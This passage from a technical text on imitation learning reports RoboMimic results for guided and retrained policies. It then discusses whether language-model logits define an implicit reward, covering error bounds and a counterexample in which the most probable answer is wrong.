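The table gives success rates on four tasks from RoboMimic. The last column shows the best policy after one or more rounds of retraining.

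| Task | Demonstrations | Copy | Copy with guidance | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 15 | 49.2% | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| Square | 30 | 56.3% | 58.4% | 73.4% |
| Transport | 10 | 46.6% | 51.4% | 70.6% |
| Tool Hang | 80 | 3.1% | 3.8% | 24.0% |

Guidance alone made little difference. Each of the first three rates has a standard error of about one percentage point, so only the gain on Transport is clearly larger than noise. Lin and colleagues also compared guidance settings on that task, which may have slightly inflated the gain.

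Retraining on successful guided rollouts helped much more, but guidance accounts for roughly half of the improvement, because retraining on unguided rollouts also helped. When Lin and colleagues retrained from scratch with 15 extra rollouts on the Can task, the success rate rose to 67.6% with guided rollouts and 57.6% with unguided ones. With 30 extra rollouts on the Square task, the rates were 71.4% and 64.9%.

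The guide was also unreliable far from the demonstrations. Lin and colleagues switch it off when the predicted state is very close to the expert's, where no correction is needed, and when it is very far away. On Transport, removing the upper distance limit reduced the gain from 4.4 points to 1.4. Applying the guide to noisy actions instead of estimates of the finished ones lowered the success rate from 51.4% to 48.9%, as expected, since the guide was trained only on clean actions.

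### Language models as imitators

Language models are also generative models trained on demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of example answers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this as behaviour cloning, and argues that only methods with a reward model can improve answers when the model is in use, for instance by filtering out poor ones.

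Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, claim that a model trained this way already contains such a reward. Before a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, it gives every token a score called a logit. Li, Xu and colleagues show that these logits solve an offline IRL problem, in which they play the part of the soft action values $Q$. Adding up the implied rewards for a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gives

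$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha\log\hat\pi(y\mid x) + \hat V(x),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model and $\alpha$ the temperature. The last term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between answers to the same question. The better answer, according to this reward, is simply the one the model is more likely to write.

The theory assumes that the people who wrote the training text were soft-optimal for the true reward, and that the model's log probabilities are accurate for every token in every context. If each log probability is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the reward's predicted probability that one answer is better than another is off by at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in an answer. With $\alpha=1$ and answers of 500 tokens, keeping this bound below 10 percentage points requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.0004, which is a severe requirement,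 especially for answers that rarely appear in the training data.

The assumption of soft-optimality is also doubtful when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives a correct answer in ten wordings, each with probability 6%, and a wrong answer in a single wording with probability 40%. Sampling from the model gives a correct answer 60% of the time, but choosing the answer with the highest learned reward always gives the wrong one. As in the three-trajectory example, the most probable output need not be a good one. The reference model used by Li, Vu and colleagues partly corrects for this.

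Li, Xu and colleagues report that their reward rated answers better than methods that prompt a language model to act as a judge, and that it could also beat reward models trained on human preferences. They also prove that further training with reinforcement learning on this reward improves the error bound from quadratic to linear in $H$. But Foster and colleagues, under their own assumptions, obtain a linear bound for cloning when a model uses the same parameters at every position, as language models do. The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning may therefore be smaller than the $H^2$ and $H$ bounds suggest.

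Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tune with the usual loss plus a term that links the value of each token to the value of the text that follows. The usual loss alone doesn't constrain this link, because adding the same number to all the logits in one context leaves the probabilities unchanged. They report benefits over supervised fine-tuning on fixed datasets, mainly because the models' answers stayed more varied while performance remained good.

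Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) propose in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a learned reward can help even if it adds no information, because judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A simple reward then takes less data to learn than a complete policy, and it narrows the search to policies that are good according to some simple reward. Their evidence comes from models trained on human preferences, which contain more information about quality than demonstrations do. In the maze, the same argument would favour a reward for reaching one corner, which is much simpler than a rule for the right acceleration at every position and speed. It gives less support to a neural-network guide with thousands of parameters, unless training favours the simple rewards among the many that fit the demonstrations.
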